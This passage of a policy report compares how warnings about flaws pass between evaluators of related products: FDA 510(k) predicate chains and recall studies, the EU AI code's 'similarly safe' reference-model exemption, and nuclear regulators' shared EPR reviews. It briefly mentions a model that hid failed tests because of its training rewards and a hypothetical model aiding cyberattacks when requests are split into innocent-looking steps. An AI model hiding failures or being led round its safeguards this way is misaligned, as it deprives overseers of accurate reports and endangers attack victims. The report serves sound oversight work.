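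Sharing the reasons for a rejection privately exposes fewer trade secrets than publishing them. On 31 August 2026, the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, signed an agreement to exchange non-public information. The SEC can check a company's statements against the FDA's records, and the FDA can refer suspicious statements to the SEC, according to The Legal 500's *SEC And FDA Formalize Information-Sharing Partnership* (2026). This could give investors some protection from misleading announcements even while the FDA is not publishing its letters. Companies working on similar medicines, or using the same factory, would still not learn why a medicine was rejected.

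## Approval by comparison with an earlier product

A company can often get a new medical device cleared for sale in the United States by showing that it resembles an older one. The FDA then relies partly on its earlier judgement of the older device, so if that device turns out to be dangerous, there is less reason to trust the newer one. The EU similarly lets an AI developer skip outside testing of a model that seems no riskier than one already on the market. Both systems extend approval from older products to newer ones more reliably than they pass on findings of safety problems.

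### How one device clears the way for another

The American shortcut is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device and names a "predicate", an older device for comparison. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the two are "substantially equivalent" only if they have the same intended use. They must also share the same technology, or the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question.

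A knee implant with a new coating can meet this test, for example, if older knee implants had other coatings. The FDA would ask the same questions about any of the coatings, such as whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant attaches to the bone.

The riskiest devices usually need full premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must show independently that the device is safe and effective. In a 510(k) review, the FDA starts from its earlier conclusion about the predicate and concentrates on the differences. This avoids repeating tests on well-understood features, but a mistake about the predicate can affect the new decision.

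Chains form because a device the FDA has cleared by comparison can itself become a predicate. Device C may resemble B, which resembled A, and so on back to a product sold before May 1976, when Congress created the current system. A device can also have several predicates. A dialysis catheter might have an outer section like one older catheter's and a tip like another's, as long as all three have the same intended use.

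Some of these family trees are large. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced which meshes had led to which, and found 11 with more than 100 descendants each. Mersilene Mesh, a pre-1976 product, had 183. The FDA's public database had no safety information on two of the 11 because they predated the system, and no summary for another six. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results and no clinical data. The database therefore gave little explanation of why the FDA had accepted these meshes, though hundreds of later approvals rested on them.

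### The descendants of recalled devices

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., JAMA, 2023) examines what happens when a predicate has a dangerous fault. The study began with all 156 of the 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves this class for devices with a high probability of harming or killing someone.

They could identify predicates for 127 of the 156 devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

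These shares are hard to interpret alone because the study started with recalled devices. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also assembled a matched comparison group of predicates. Devices that reached the market through a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices in the comparison group. The true ratio could plausibly be between 3.6 and 11.4.

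Even with a sixfold increase in risk, most descendants of recalled predicates would not have a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that 0.9% of 510(k) devices have a Class I recall within nine years. If the comparison group had that average risk, the descendants' risk would be about 6%. The starting risk also varies with the type of device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. A recalled predicate is therefore a good reason to examine a new device more closely, but not to reject it outright.

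The study is cross-sectional, meaning that it looks for patterns in existing records, so it cannot show that the older device's fault caused the newer one's recall. A manufacturer with poor quality control might recall two devices for unrelated reasons. Some types of device may also be recalled more often than others, and matching can only partly correct for this. To measure carry-over directly, researchers would have to compare the causes of the two recalls in each pair.

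The headline figures also do not distinguish devices cleared after the predicate's recall from those cleared before it. The FDA could have considered the recall when reviewing a device cleared afterward, but a device cleared earlier was already in use, and only a later warning could have helped.

A second study, published in JAMA the same day, covered recalls more broadly. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. According to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), devices with several predicates had more recalls, perhaps because features that are safe separately can interact badly. Checking each predicate's own record would miss such faults.

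### Why the recalls did not follow the family tree

The FDA clears devices and also keeps the records of their recalls. None of the obstacles that keep AI evaluators from talking to one another, such as confidentiality contracts and rival clients, prevented the FDA from linking its clearance records to its recall records.

The main obstacle was the law, which disqualifies a predicate only if the FDA itself has taken the device off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily, so a device may remain eligible as a predicate even after a Class I recall. Joseph Ross of Yale, one of the JAMA researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that only Congress could close this loophole. His colleague Kushal Kadakia added that many patients and doctors may not know the loophole exists.

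There are reasons not to ban every recalled predicate. A recall may correct a device without ending its sale, and a later device may resemble the corrected version. A bad batch or a misleading label may have caused the recall, and a competitor copying the design would not copy either of those. A manufacturer may even have designed the new device to fix the old one's fault. If no other predicate were available, a ban could force that manufacturer into a longer and more expensive review. Karaca-Mandic, a researcher on the second study, defended the 510(k) route as a source of innovation and competition, though she wanted more guidance for devices with risky characteristics.

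It is also hard to trace the later devices that relied on an older one, because an application names the older device but the older device's file does not list the later applications that cite it. To find these later devices, Kadakia and colleagues had to combine the FDA's recall lists with its device database and a separate "regulatory intelligence platform". Outsiders cannot always identify the predicate, because a manufacturer can file a short statement instead of the public summary that names it. The FDA has the underlying applications, so it could build an index of the later devices that cite each older one. Congress has already told it to assess recall information routinely and look for ways to reduce the risks.

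The agency's first, simpler proposal, in 2018, was to steer manufacturers away from old predicates. It also considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. Commenters persuaded it that a predicate's age was a poor guide to its safety, since an old implant may have a long record of safe use. The second JAMA study's result on older predicates supports their view.

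The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) instead asks manufacturers to check each candidate's record and prefer a predicate that passed up-to-date tests, has performed as expected, and has no unresolved safety problem or design-related recall. In one example, the manufacturer of a guidewire for heart procedures has four possible predicates. One often fractures, another has had a design-related recall, and a third passed only outdated tests, so the manufacturer picks the fourth.

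This is advice, however, and the law would have let the manufacturer pick any of the four. In another example, the only possible predicate for a bone-scanning device has been recalled for a design-related problem. The manufacturer uses it anyway, discloses the recall and describes tests showing that the new device avoids the problem. That seems a sensible compromise, because the reviewer learns both the finding and its cause.

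The draft leaves the search to the manufacturer, which has an interest in a quick clearance. It recommends searching for recalls of only the possible predicates themselves. If A has been recalled but B has not, a manufacturer comparing its device with B would find no recall. It might still learn of the problem from an FDA safety warning, which can cover similar products from several companies. The draft applies only to devices still seeking clearance, not to descendants already in hospitals.

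Manufacturers have their own reason to be careful, since a company that ignores a predicate's recall could face an expensive recall itself. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports that one industry expert called the two studies a "shot across the bow" for companies developing 510(k) devices.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a comparable shortcut. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with "systemic risk", which includes help with weapons or computer attacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. According to the European Commission, only a small number of developers make such models.

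A signatory normally has to let independent outside evaluators test such a model, unless it searches for qualified ones and cannot appoint any. It is also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for the exemption on computer attacks but not on biological weapons.

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

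- It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

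The newer model must meet three conditions of its own. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer must allow a wide safety margin.

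The first condition for a reference model resembles how the United States treats medical devices from before 1976. An older AI model can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think it dangerous. That may be reasonable for a model that millions of people have used without serious harm. But public use might not reveal a rare flaw, or one that a malicious user kept secret.

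The benchmark condition works best for dangerous abilities. If a new model knows less about viruses than the reference model does, it can probably give less help with a biological weapon. Low scores are less reassuring about behaviour, since a weaker model could still conceal its mistakes or follow harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless material has weakened models' safety training, and a developer that had not tested for this might honestly say it knew of no difference.

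The exemption also reduces scrutiny after release. The developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update to its report, even for one of its most capable models, and need not publish a summary of the report. The AI Office still receives the full report, in which the developer must explain why both models meet their conditions.

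The developer judges for itself whether the comparison holds and reports its judgement, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Unlike the FDA, the AI Office does not have to agree before the developer relies on the comparison. Developers were expected to use this option. For example, METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in a template that companies could adapt for their own safety rules.

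### Using another developer's model

A developer can use a competitor's model as the reference if it has sufficient visibility into that model. Under the code, visibility is assumed to be sufficient when the developer has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's weights. Without that access, the developer would have to explain in its report how it knows enough, which would be hard with a closed model such as Claude. Downloadable weights would help, but the developer would still need information about the model's behaviour and safeguards, among other things, and would have to allow for whatever it could not find out.

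This condition is meant to ensure that the developer understands the reference model when it makes the comparison. But the code does not require the reference model's developer to keep a list of who relies on the model or to warn them about new flaws, so a company that fine-tunes an open model could have an accurate account of that model in January and an outdated one by March.

### When the reference model fails

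If a model loses its status as a safe reference, any developer that relied on it has six months to choose between finding another reference model that justifies the same conclusion and completing everything the exemption let it skip, including the outside evaluation. The American rules on predicates have no equivalent for devices already on sale.

A developer could retire a model before the six-month deadline without completing the missing tests. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the first version of V3 after about three months. The code also does not specify who decides that a reference model has lost its status, and a developer that disputed the decision might start counting the six months late.

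A developer has six months to replace a missing justification, but other duties can apply sooner. If a serious incident or near miss involving the reference model undermines the case for the newer one, the newer model's developer must update its report within a "reasonable amount of time" and give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the developer concludes that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, it must fix, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, even if the six months have not ended.

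Under the code, developers only have to tell the AI Office about these updates, so competitors, outside evaluators and the public may hear nothing. The code encourages developers to cooperate and mentions agreements to share safety information, but leaves it up to them whether to make such agreements.

### A flaw in A, after the approval of B and C

Suppose three companies make catheters A, B and C. The FDA clears B because it resembles A, and then clears C because it resembles B. A's tip starts to break off inside patients, and its manufacturer recalls the catheter because the material is too weak.

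A's manufacturer has to deal with A, but the recall does not cancel the clearance of B or C, even if all three tips use the same material. The companies that make B and C remain responsible for their own products and would be wise to check them, but the rules on predicates do not require them to reopen the comparison. The FDA can investigate B and C if it notices the connection. If a fourth company then compares a new catheter with C, it will find no recalls of C.

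Suppose A, B and C are AI models from one developer that has signed the EU code. The developer assessed A fully, then treated B as similarly safe to A, and C as similarly safe to B. An evaluator finds that A will help with a serious cyberattack if the user splits the request into innocent-looking steps. The developer has to reassess A and can no longer use it as a reference for this risk. It then has six months to find another reference model for B or complete B's missing tests.

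C's treatment depends on whether B could serve as a reference model. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and the code describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On a strict reading, B therefore did not qualify, and the developer should have compared C directly with A. C's six months would then begin when B's did.

On a looser reading, B did qualify, because it had completed every part of the assessment that applied to it. The developer might then argue that B remains a valid reference until its own six months run out, and that C has another six months after that, which could leave C without a sound justification for a year. The argument is weak, because the flaw in A is a reasonable ground to doubt B, but a clearer rule would prevent it.

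The strict reading also limits gradual drift. Suppose each model may score one point higher than its reference because one point is within the margin of error. After ten steps, the latest model could score ten points higher than A even though no model failed its comparison. If every model had to be compared with A, the developer would notice the difference much sooner.

The situation is worse if a different company makes C. The table below compares what each party would have to do in that case with what happens for the catheters.

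| Party | Catheters under the 510(k) rules | AI models under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A's maker | Recalls or corrects A, usually voluntarily | Reassesses A, reports to the AI Office and restricts or withdraws A if necessary |
| B's maker | Keeps its clearance, with no duty to repeat the comparison | Has six months to find another reference or complete the missing tests |
| C's maker | Keeps its clearance, with no duty to repeat the comparison | Has the same duty once its reference loses its status, but may not know that it has |
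| The regulator | Can investigate B and C, but the recall does not cancel their clearances | Receives the reports, but the code does not require it to warn C's developer |

The AI Office would be well placed to pass on the warning because it would have C's report, which names B as the reference, and B's, which names A. It could trace the chain without asking any developer to reveal its models' ancestry to a competitor. Developers would also have to consider the warning, because the code requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify a model's risks. But somebody at the office would have to look for the connection, as somebody at the FDA would have to for the catheters.

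A's evaluator could not easily do this instead. Its contract might forbid it to contact C's developer, and it would probably not know that C existed. There might also be no fellow evaluator to warn, because the comparison with B may have exempted C from outside testing for the risk in question.

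## Nuclear regulators reviewing the same reactor design

Nuclear regulators can easily find out which plants share a design because companies sell few designs and build few plants. In 2006 national regulators set up the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) so that those reviewing the same design could compare findings. Each country still made its own licensing decisions. The programme's longest public record of a shared flaw concerns the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), a large French design that regulators in Europe, Asia and North America began reviewing at about the same time.

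### Who joined and what they shared

A regulator could join the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) if its country had committed to building a new reactor or had firm plans to build one. According to the *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022), existing members must agree to admit a new one, and three interested regulators are enough to start a group on one design. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, provides the secretariat. According to the NEA, the programme had members from 15 countries in October 2020, including China, France, Russia and the United States.

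The entry rule meant that most members had their own review to contribute, but it also made membership unstable. Finland, France and the United States started the EPR group in January 2008, and Britain, China and Canada soon joined, followed by India and Sweden. Canada left in 2012, the United States in 2016 and Sweden in 2019, after their reviews or building projects had ended or stalled.

MDEP members told one another how their reviews were going, what they had asked the manufacturer and what they had decided, and shared some of the independent calculations they had commissioned. If they agreed on an issue, they could publish a "common position". If national rules prevented agreement, they could write a technical report on the reasons. The programme published 39 common positions between 2006 and 2021, according to NEA's *Programme to review new reactor designs enters new phase*. MDEP's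 *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2021 to June 2023* (2026) explains that no regulator has to follow these positions and that a country that wants to adopt one does so through its own procedures.

The regulators also used successful tests. Some tests are needed only at the first plant of a design, so members of the EPR group observed vibration measurements inside the reactor vessel at Taishan 1 in China. The regulators then advised companies, in a common position, on how to rely on such a test when seeking approval for a later plant. Sharing successful results is worthwhile in this case because the test is expensive and the later plant is nearly the same.

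To protect company secrets, the 2022 terms let a regulator mark a document as proprietary. Recipients may then use it only for the programme's work and show it only to staff and technical advisers who need it. A regulator that cannot keep to these limits must say so, and the sender decides whether to share the document anyway. The restrictions still apply after a country leaves the programme. Members keep documents in a password-protected library with a separate area for each working group.

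The EPR group's closing report (MDEP, 2021) says that members only partly met their goal of sharing detailed design information, because every country classed some of it as confidential. Distributing this material "proved too difficult even within the MDEP framework". The group therefore invited the manufacturer and the companies applying for licences to explain selected topics. With those companies' approval, the group's experts could also use some of the detailed risk calculations.

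The group did solve a different secrecy problem. A company building an EPR could not tell its own regulator about EPR projects in other countries, but the regulators could tell one another about their projects.

### The objection to the EPR's control systems

A reactor's control systems operate it in normal conditions, and its safety systems take over when something goes wrong. The two should be independent, so that one fault cannot disable both. In the original EPR design, data links connected them closely.

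The manufacturer, Areva, said in a statement reported by Nuclear Engineering International that Finland's regulator, STUK, first raised questions in December 2008. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made the matter a formal issue in April 2009 in a letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*. The French regulator, ASN, followed in October.

On 2 November the three regulators published a shared objection, ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They said the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, and that Areva and the companies planning to run the reactors had agreed to change its architecture. Each regulator would review the changes for its own country, and they expected the solutions to be similar but not necessarily identical.

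WISE, an anti-nuclear group, complained that ASN had stayed silent over the summer after the British and Finnish regulators voiced concerns about the EPR's control systems. ASN had said at the time that it was still assessing them. It is hard to know whether ASN would have reached the same view alone. The three regulators wrote that each had raised the issue in its own assessment, but their specialists had been meeting to discuss the control systems since January 2008.

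Areva replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and that it was making adaptations "to meet local standards". That was partly true, since national rules did differ. But three regulators had objected on the same principle, which made this answer less convincing than if only one had objected.

HSE closed its formal issue in 2010 after Areva and the French power company EDF modified the design. It was satisfied with most of the main changes, though some work remained, according to Energia.gr's *UK nuclear body closes regulatory issue on EPR reactor*. The regulators also discussed other weaknesses. In a few cases, a system held to less strict safety requirements controlled the heating or ventilation of more important equipment. The regulators asked for changes so that a failure in that system could not disable the equipment.

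The programme expanded the joint statement into a common position in December 2010 and updated it ten years later. The regulators of China, Finland, France, Sweden and Britain supported the later version, MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). India's regulator, which had not started its design review, had no objection.

By then the regulators knew that they were not all reviewing quite the same product. At first they had had "an impression of a standard EPR design", but as they compared notes they found differences between the control systems planned for Finland, France, Britain and China:

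- The plants had different backup systems.
- They had different ways of deciding which command takes priority when systems send conflicting ones.
- The countries classified equipment differently by its importance to safety.
- They also differed on how far digital equipment could be trusted with safety functions.

Some of these differences came from national rules and others from the preferences of customers and designers. The regulators thought backup systems could make the EPR safer, but noted that an extra system needs maintenance and calibration, and that mistakes in this work cause more shared failures than design faults do. So Britain could agree with Finland about the flaw and still have good reason to examine Finland's remedy before accepting it.

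### Flawed steel at Flamanville

The second EPR finding concerned the steel of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel. French rules from 2005 required manufacturers to test ordinary parts of such equipment as well as the most stressed ones. ASN reminded Areva of this in July 2007, according to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor*. But it was late 2014 before Areva told ASN that tests on a vessel head like the one for Flamanville, in Normandy, had found an area with too much carbon (ASN 2015). The excess carbon made the steel less tough than expected.

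ASN announced the flaw on 7 April 2015. It had also informed the regulators of other countries building EPRs, according to its *Flamanville EPR reactor vessel manufacturing anomalies*. The next day, ASN said the same manufacturer, Creusot Forge, had made parts for China's Taishan 1 and 2, according to Reuters' *Areva unit linked to nuclear reactor anomalies also supplied China* (2015). Yves Marignac wrote in his critical analysis, *Fabrication Flaws in the Pressure Vessel of the EPR Flamanville-3*, that at least some of the Taishan vessel heads or bottoms were apparently affected too. He could not tell whether the forge had already made parts for Hinkley Point C, the EPR planned in Britain. Britain's regulator said lessons should be learned from the French problems, according to BBC's *Nuclear power* (2015).

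In September 2015, after receiving the first warning, foreign regulators concerned with EPR construction observed a meeting of ASN's expert committee about the flaw. They could follow the French experts' discussion of the evidence without taking part in the French decision.

Concerns soon extended beyond EPRs. ASN had asked Areva to review past work at Creusot Forge, and the company found irregularities in its manufacturing records. ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* gives an early count of 87 irregularities concerning EDF reactors already in operation and 20 concerning equipment for Flamanville. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in June 2016 ASN also identified 18 operating French reactors whose steam generators might contain high-carbon steel, and later ordered extra inspections at some of them. None of the 18 was an EPR, so a warning sent only to people reviewing the same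 design would have missed them, as with the contaminated drug plant in Indiana.

The programme had a separate group in which regulators shared findings from inspections of common suppliers. From 28 November to 2 December 2016, American, British, Canadian, Chinese and Finnish inspectors joined ASN at Areva's Creusot Forge plant, according to ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant* (2017). Canada had left the EPR group four years earlier, but reactors in various countries contained parts from Creusot. The inspectors examined how Areva was checking its old files and what it had changed at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN sets conditions for Creusot Forge restart*. Geert De Clercq of Reuters reported that French and foreign regulators said the irregularities in the records posed no safety risk.

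Each country still made its own decision about its reactors. In October 2017, ASN concluded that the steel in Flamanville's vessel was strong enough for use, though the vessel's head is to be replaced at the first refuelling shutdown. China's two reactors entered commercial operation in 2018 and 2019, while Flamanville did not reach full power until 2025. China's regulator had received the French warning about three years before Taishan 1 began commercial operation, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the warning influenced its decision.

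A later finding at Taishan was also useful in France. In 2021, radiation rose in the cooling circuit of Taishan 1 because the casings of a few fuel rods were damaged. The Chinese authorities estimated that about five of more than 60,000 rods were affected. EDF has since decided to rearrange the core at Flamanville to prevent similar leaks, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power*. EDF may have learned of the problem through the industry rather than from the regulators.

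### What the exchange cost

The regulators described the burden mainly in terms of staff time. The terms of reference mention a yearly voluntary contribution towards shared expenses but give no amount. MDEP's closing report says that finding people to finish the group's work on time was always a challenge, because the same specialists were busy with reviews in their own countries.

After an early reorganisation, the EPR group had up to five specialist subgroups on subjects such as severe accidents and control systems. The subgroups met in different countries, often near a regulator's office or a building site, so that the right experts could attend. The group reported to a steering committee that met three times a year, according to NEA's *EPR Working Group (EPRWG)*. In 14 years it produced seven common positions and seven technical reports of its own. Members also exchanged questions and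 analyses that they did not publish, so the group's full output was larger.

Progress was slow partly because the national reviews were at different stages. A problem that was urgent in Finland might not yet matter in Britain, and regulators could say less about an assessment they had not finished. One report compared risk calculations for the Finnish, French, British and American designs, but by the time it was ready, the main work was several years old and did not include recent changes to the reactors.

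National rules added to the work. The members could not reach a common position on some subjects, or agreed only on general principles. European regulators found agreement somewhat easier because they already worked together through other bodies.

Members also have to translate documents themselves if they want them in a language other than English. Only the English version is official. ASN translated the joint statement, which was only eight paragraphs long. The technical reports would take much more work.

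The regulators say they could rely on some of one another's conclusions without repeating all the work. This is their own judgement, and they have not given a figure for the hours saved.

### After the EPR reviews

The EPR group closed under the programme's rules at the end of 2021, when its members no longer expected to produce anything within two years. Groups on two other designs closed too. The EPR regulators still wanted to discuss how the finished reactors were performing, which was outside the programme's remit, so they moved that work to another NEA committee. ASN still meets its Finnish, Chinese and British counterparts in a forum on EPRs.

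By January 2022 the programme had only eight members. Finland and Britain left later that year after plans for new reactors fell through. NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*, last reviewed in March 2026, lists four working groups, with regulators from Argentina, Brazil, China, Hungary, India, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The NEA notes elsewhere that its parent organisation, the OECD, has suspended Russia from the agency. Even so, a Russian official chaired the programme until September 2025 and is now its vice-chair. Technical cooperation can evidently survive a serious political dispute, at least among countries that still want to build the same reactors.

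### Why AI evaluators would find it harder

Only four EPR reactors had reached full power by the end of 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Flamanville-3 reaches full power*. A regulator could therefore list every plant to which a finding might apply, whereas nobody could list every fine-tuned copy of an AI model with public weights.

The regulators were also state bodies that could refuse a licence, so Areva had to answer their questions. They did not compete for Areva's business and, unlike many AI evaluators, did not depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Government AI institutes that test a model jointly are the closest equivalent, but they generally need the developer's agreement.

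The nuclear regulators also had more time than AI evaluators do. Construction at Flamanville began in 2007 and the reactor took 18 years to reach full power, so a joint position that took a year to negotiate could still be useful. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. On a schedule like that, AI evaluators would have to copy the programme's informal side, in which each regulator had named contacts at the others and could discuss a problem with them before anyone drafted a joint document.

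Finally, one manufacturer supplied the basic design, although other companies designed some of the control systems. When Areva let Finnish and French regulators discuss its reactor, it was not revealing its secrets to the evaluators of a competitor's product. It also stood to gain if the regulators agreed, because it could then sell a more uniform design. Anthropic has no similar reason to help people testing GPT models. It could, however, let all the evaluators of Claude models exchange findings, which would put it in much the same position as Areva.

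## What the cases share, where they differ and what sharing costs

Evaluators, developers and regulators have made very different arrangements for passing on bad news:

| Case | What triggers sharing | What passes on | Who receives it | Compulsory? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's faulty test, 2026 | A client finds the fault | The fault and each client's own incidents | Irregular's other clients | No known duty | Developers learned of break-ins that had already happened |
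| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | An evaluator finishes a report | Conclusions, with redactions | The developer, then the public | No duty to warn a rival's evaluators | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's joint exercise, 2025 | The companies agree to test each other's models | Results and some tests | Each other, then the public | No | Many of the same faults in both companies' models, and better tests |
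| Frontier Model Forum | A member decides to warn the others | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member firms | No | Benefits that outsiders cannot check |
| Network of government institutes | Members hold a joint exercise | Methods and results | Member institutes | No | Common methods, but no rule on sharing findings |
| FLARE-AI | A researcher finds a flaw in a public model | A standard report | Whoever the researcher chooses | No | Few direct recipients by July 2026 |
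| EU AI Act, Article 45 | A certifier refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate | The decision, plus relevant information for certifiers of similar systems | All certifiers and the national authority | Yes | Few applications to refuse so far |
| EU medical devices | A certifier refuses a device or a manufacturer withdraws its application | Mainly the decision | Other certifiers, and the public for refusals | Yes | 989 refusals by February 2026, with an unknown effect on shopping |
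| US ethics boards | Another board has already reviewed the study | Whatever the applicant volunteers | The next board | No, the FDA dropped the idea | Nobody knows how common shopping is |
| FDA refusal letters | The FDA refuses a medicine | Its reasons, redacted | The public | The FDA decides | Exposed misleading company statements, but publication is irregular |
| US devices cleared by comparison | A manufacturer recalls an older device | The recall | The public | No duty to recheck later devices | Serious recalls 6.4 times as likely after a predicate's serious recall |
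| EU code for general-purpose models | A reference model proves unsafe | Updated risk reports | The AI Office | Yes, for developers that sign | Not known |
| Nuclear regulators | Several countries review one design | Questions, analyses and joint positions | Member regulators | No | The EPR's manufacturer changed its control systems |

### Patterns and exceptions

None of these arrangements requires anyone to share a finding about a model such as Claude or GPT with the people testing a related model. Only European certifiers have a duty to tell other evaluators, and they can keep a product off the market. A manufacturer that dislikes this duty still needs a certificate, whereas an AI developer that dislikes an outside evaluator's terms can usually release its model anyway. But the power to refuse a product does not guarantee that information reaches the right people. The FDA can refuse medical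 devices, yet a recall does not change the clearances of later devices.

Compulsory notices tend to contain less than voluntary exchanges. European device certifiers mostly report decisions, whereas the nuclear regulators volunteered calculations and Anthropic and OpenAI described each other's failures in detail. People who have to share often send the minimum. The FDA's refusal letters are an exception, because the agency can publish detailed reasons without the company's agreement.

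Findings were shared fastest when the sender had little to lose by sharing them. Irregular, for example, warned OpenAI within two days. Yet no public account mentions Anthropic warning Britain's AI Security Institute, though it would have lost little by doing so. Sharing also depends on someone thinking of who needs to know.

Lists of recipients based on a product's name or purpose miss many of those affected. The contaminated drug plant and the high-carbon steel both affected products that such lists would have left out. Irregular reached the right developers because it knew who had used its test.

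Few of the cases have a measured result. The best figures come from American medical devices, where researchers could link clearance and recall records. These figures mostly show what happens when findings about one device do not reach the evaluators of related devices. Nobody appears to have compared evaluators who received warnings with evaluators who did not. Estimates of the drawbacks of sharing also rest largely on argument and invented numbers. The exception is the effect of an earlier verdict on a second expert, which researchers have tested directly.

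### Trade secrets and staff time

The cause of a flaw can be both the most useful part of a warning and a trade secret, as with the rewards that led a model to hide failed tests. Evaluator A can share the symptom and a way to test for it without revealing the cause. Evaluator B can then look for the flaw, but B's developer still has to work out what caused it. Strict handling rules help only partly, since the nuclear regulators had them and still struggled to circulate detailed design information.

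Shared findings also take time to review. Suppose ten evaluators each send 20 findings a year to all the others, and each finding takes two hours to compare with current work. Every evaluator would receive 180 findings and spend 360 hours, or nine working weeks, on them. If each finding went only to the two evaluators with the most closely related models, the average would fall to 80 hours. But someone would have to pick those two, and a wrong choice could leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered.

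A standard form would help, but the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared sort flaws and harms into different categories, so a recipient cannot easily transfer a report from one system to another.

### False alarms

A's finding may be wrong, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones when a flaw is rare. Suppose 5% of models have a flaw, and a test detects it in half of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the models without it. Out of 1,000 models, the test correctly flags 25 and wrongly flags about 48, so about two out of three warnings are false.

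A could run a second, independent test before warning anyone. With the same error rates, about 12 of the real flaws and two of the false alarms would show up in both tests, so about five in six warnings would be right. But A would then not report half of the real flaws its first test had detected. It could instead send the first result immediately, mark it as unconfirmed, and promise to send any correction to everyone who received it.

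If a false alarm from A leads B's developer to postpone a release, though, a later correction cannot undo the delay. The developer may also fear that lawyers will use even an unconfirmed warning against it if something later goes wrong, much as the gene therapists feared would happen to ethics boards. Some developers might prefer not to receive such warnings.

### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between competitors. According to ProMarket, the US Justice Department holds that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. A safety finding might reveal what a rival's unreleased model can do or when it will go on sale. Developers run most of the legal risk because they are the ones competing, but an evaluator who passed such information between clients could become a channel for an illegal agreement.

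According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, company lawyers do not let researchers directly contact their counterparts elsewhere because antitrust law is too unclear. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify outsiders' attempts to distil their models, and had not discussed how to counter them. The Just Security article is not a neutral source, because its writers' institute advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may also hinder joint tests of unreleased models.

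Enforcers doubt that the law is such an obstacle. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that any leading AI company could have a meeting about its concerns but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Legal worries may limit cooperation, but they have not prevented it. An OpenAI executive said the same week that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies had also begun exchanging information about distillation through the forum by April.

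The two sides are partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanges about weaknesses and threats from agreements about when to release a model or how fast to develop it. Exchanges about weaknesses resemble the sharing of cybersecurity data that American agencies endorsed in 2014, while agreements on release dates could restrict competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey on coordinated slowdowns, most of the competition experts opposed an antitrust exemption, though many thought official guidance would be useful. Sharing a description of a flaw, without prices, plans or release dates, should be easier to defend than agreeing to a slowdown.

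But making a finding safer to share under competition law can make it less useful. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, proposes that the agencies presume an exchange lawful if the information is routine, old and combined so that it does not identify a company. To be useful, a warning about a related model usually has to be recent and name the model. The presumption would not cover such a warning, though that would not make sharing it illegal.

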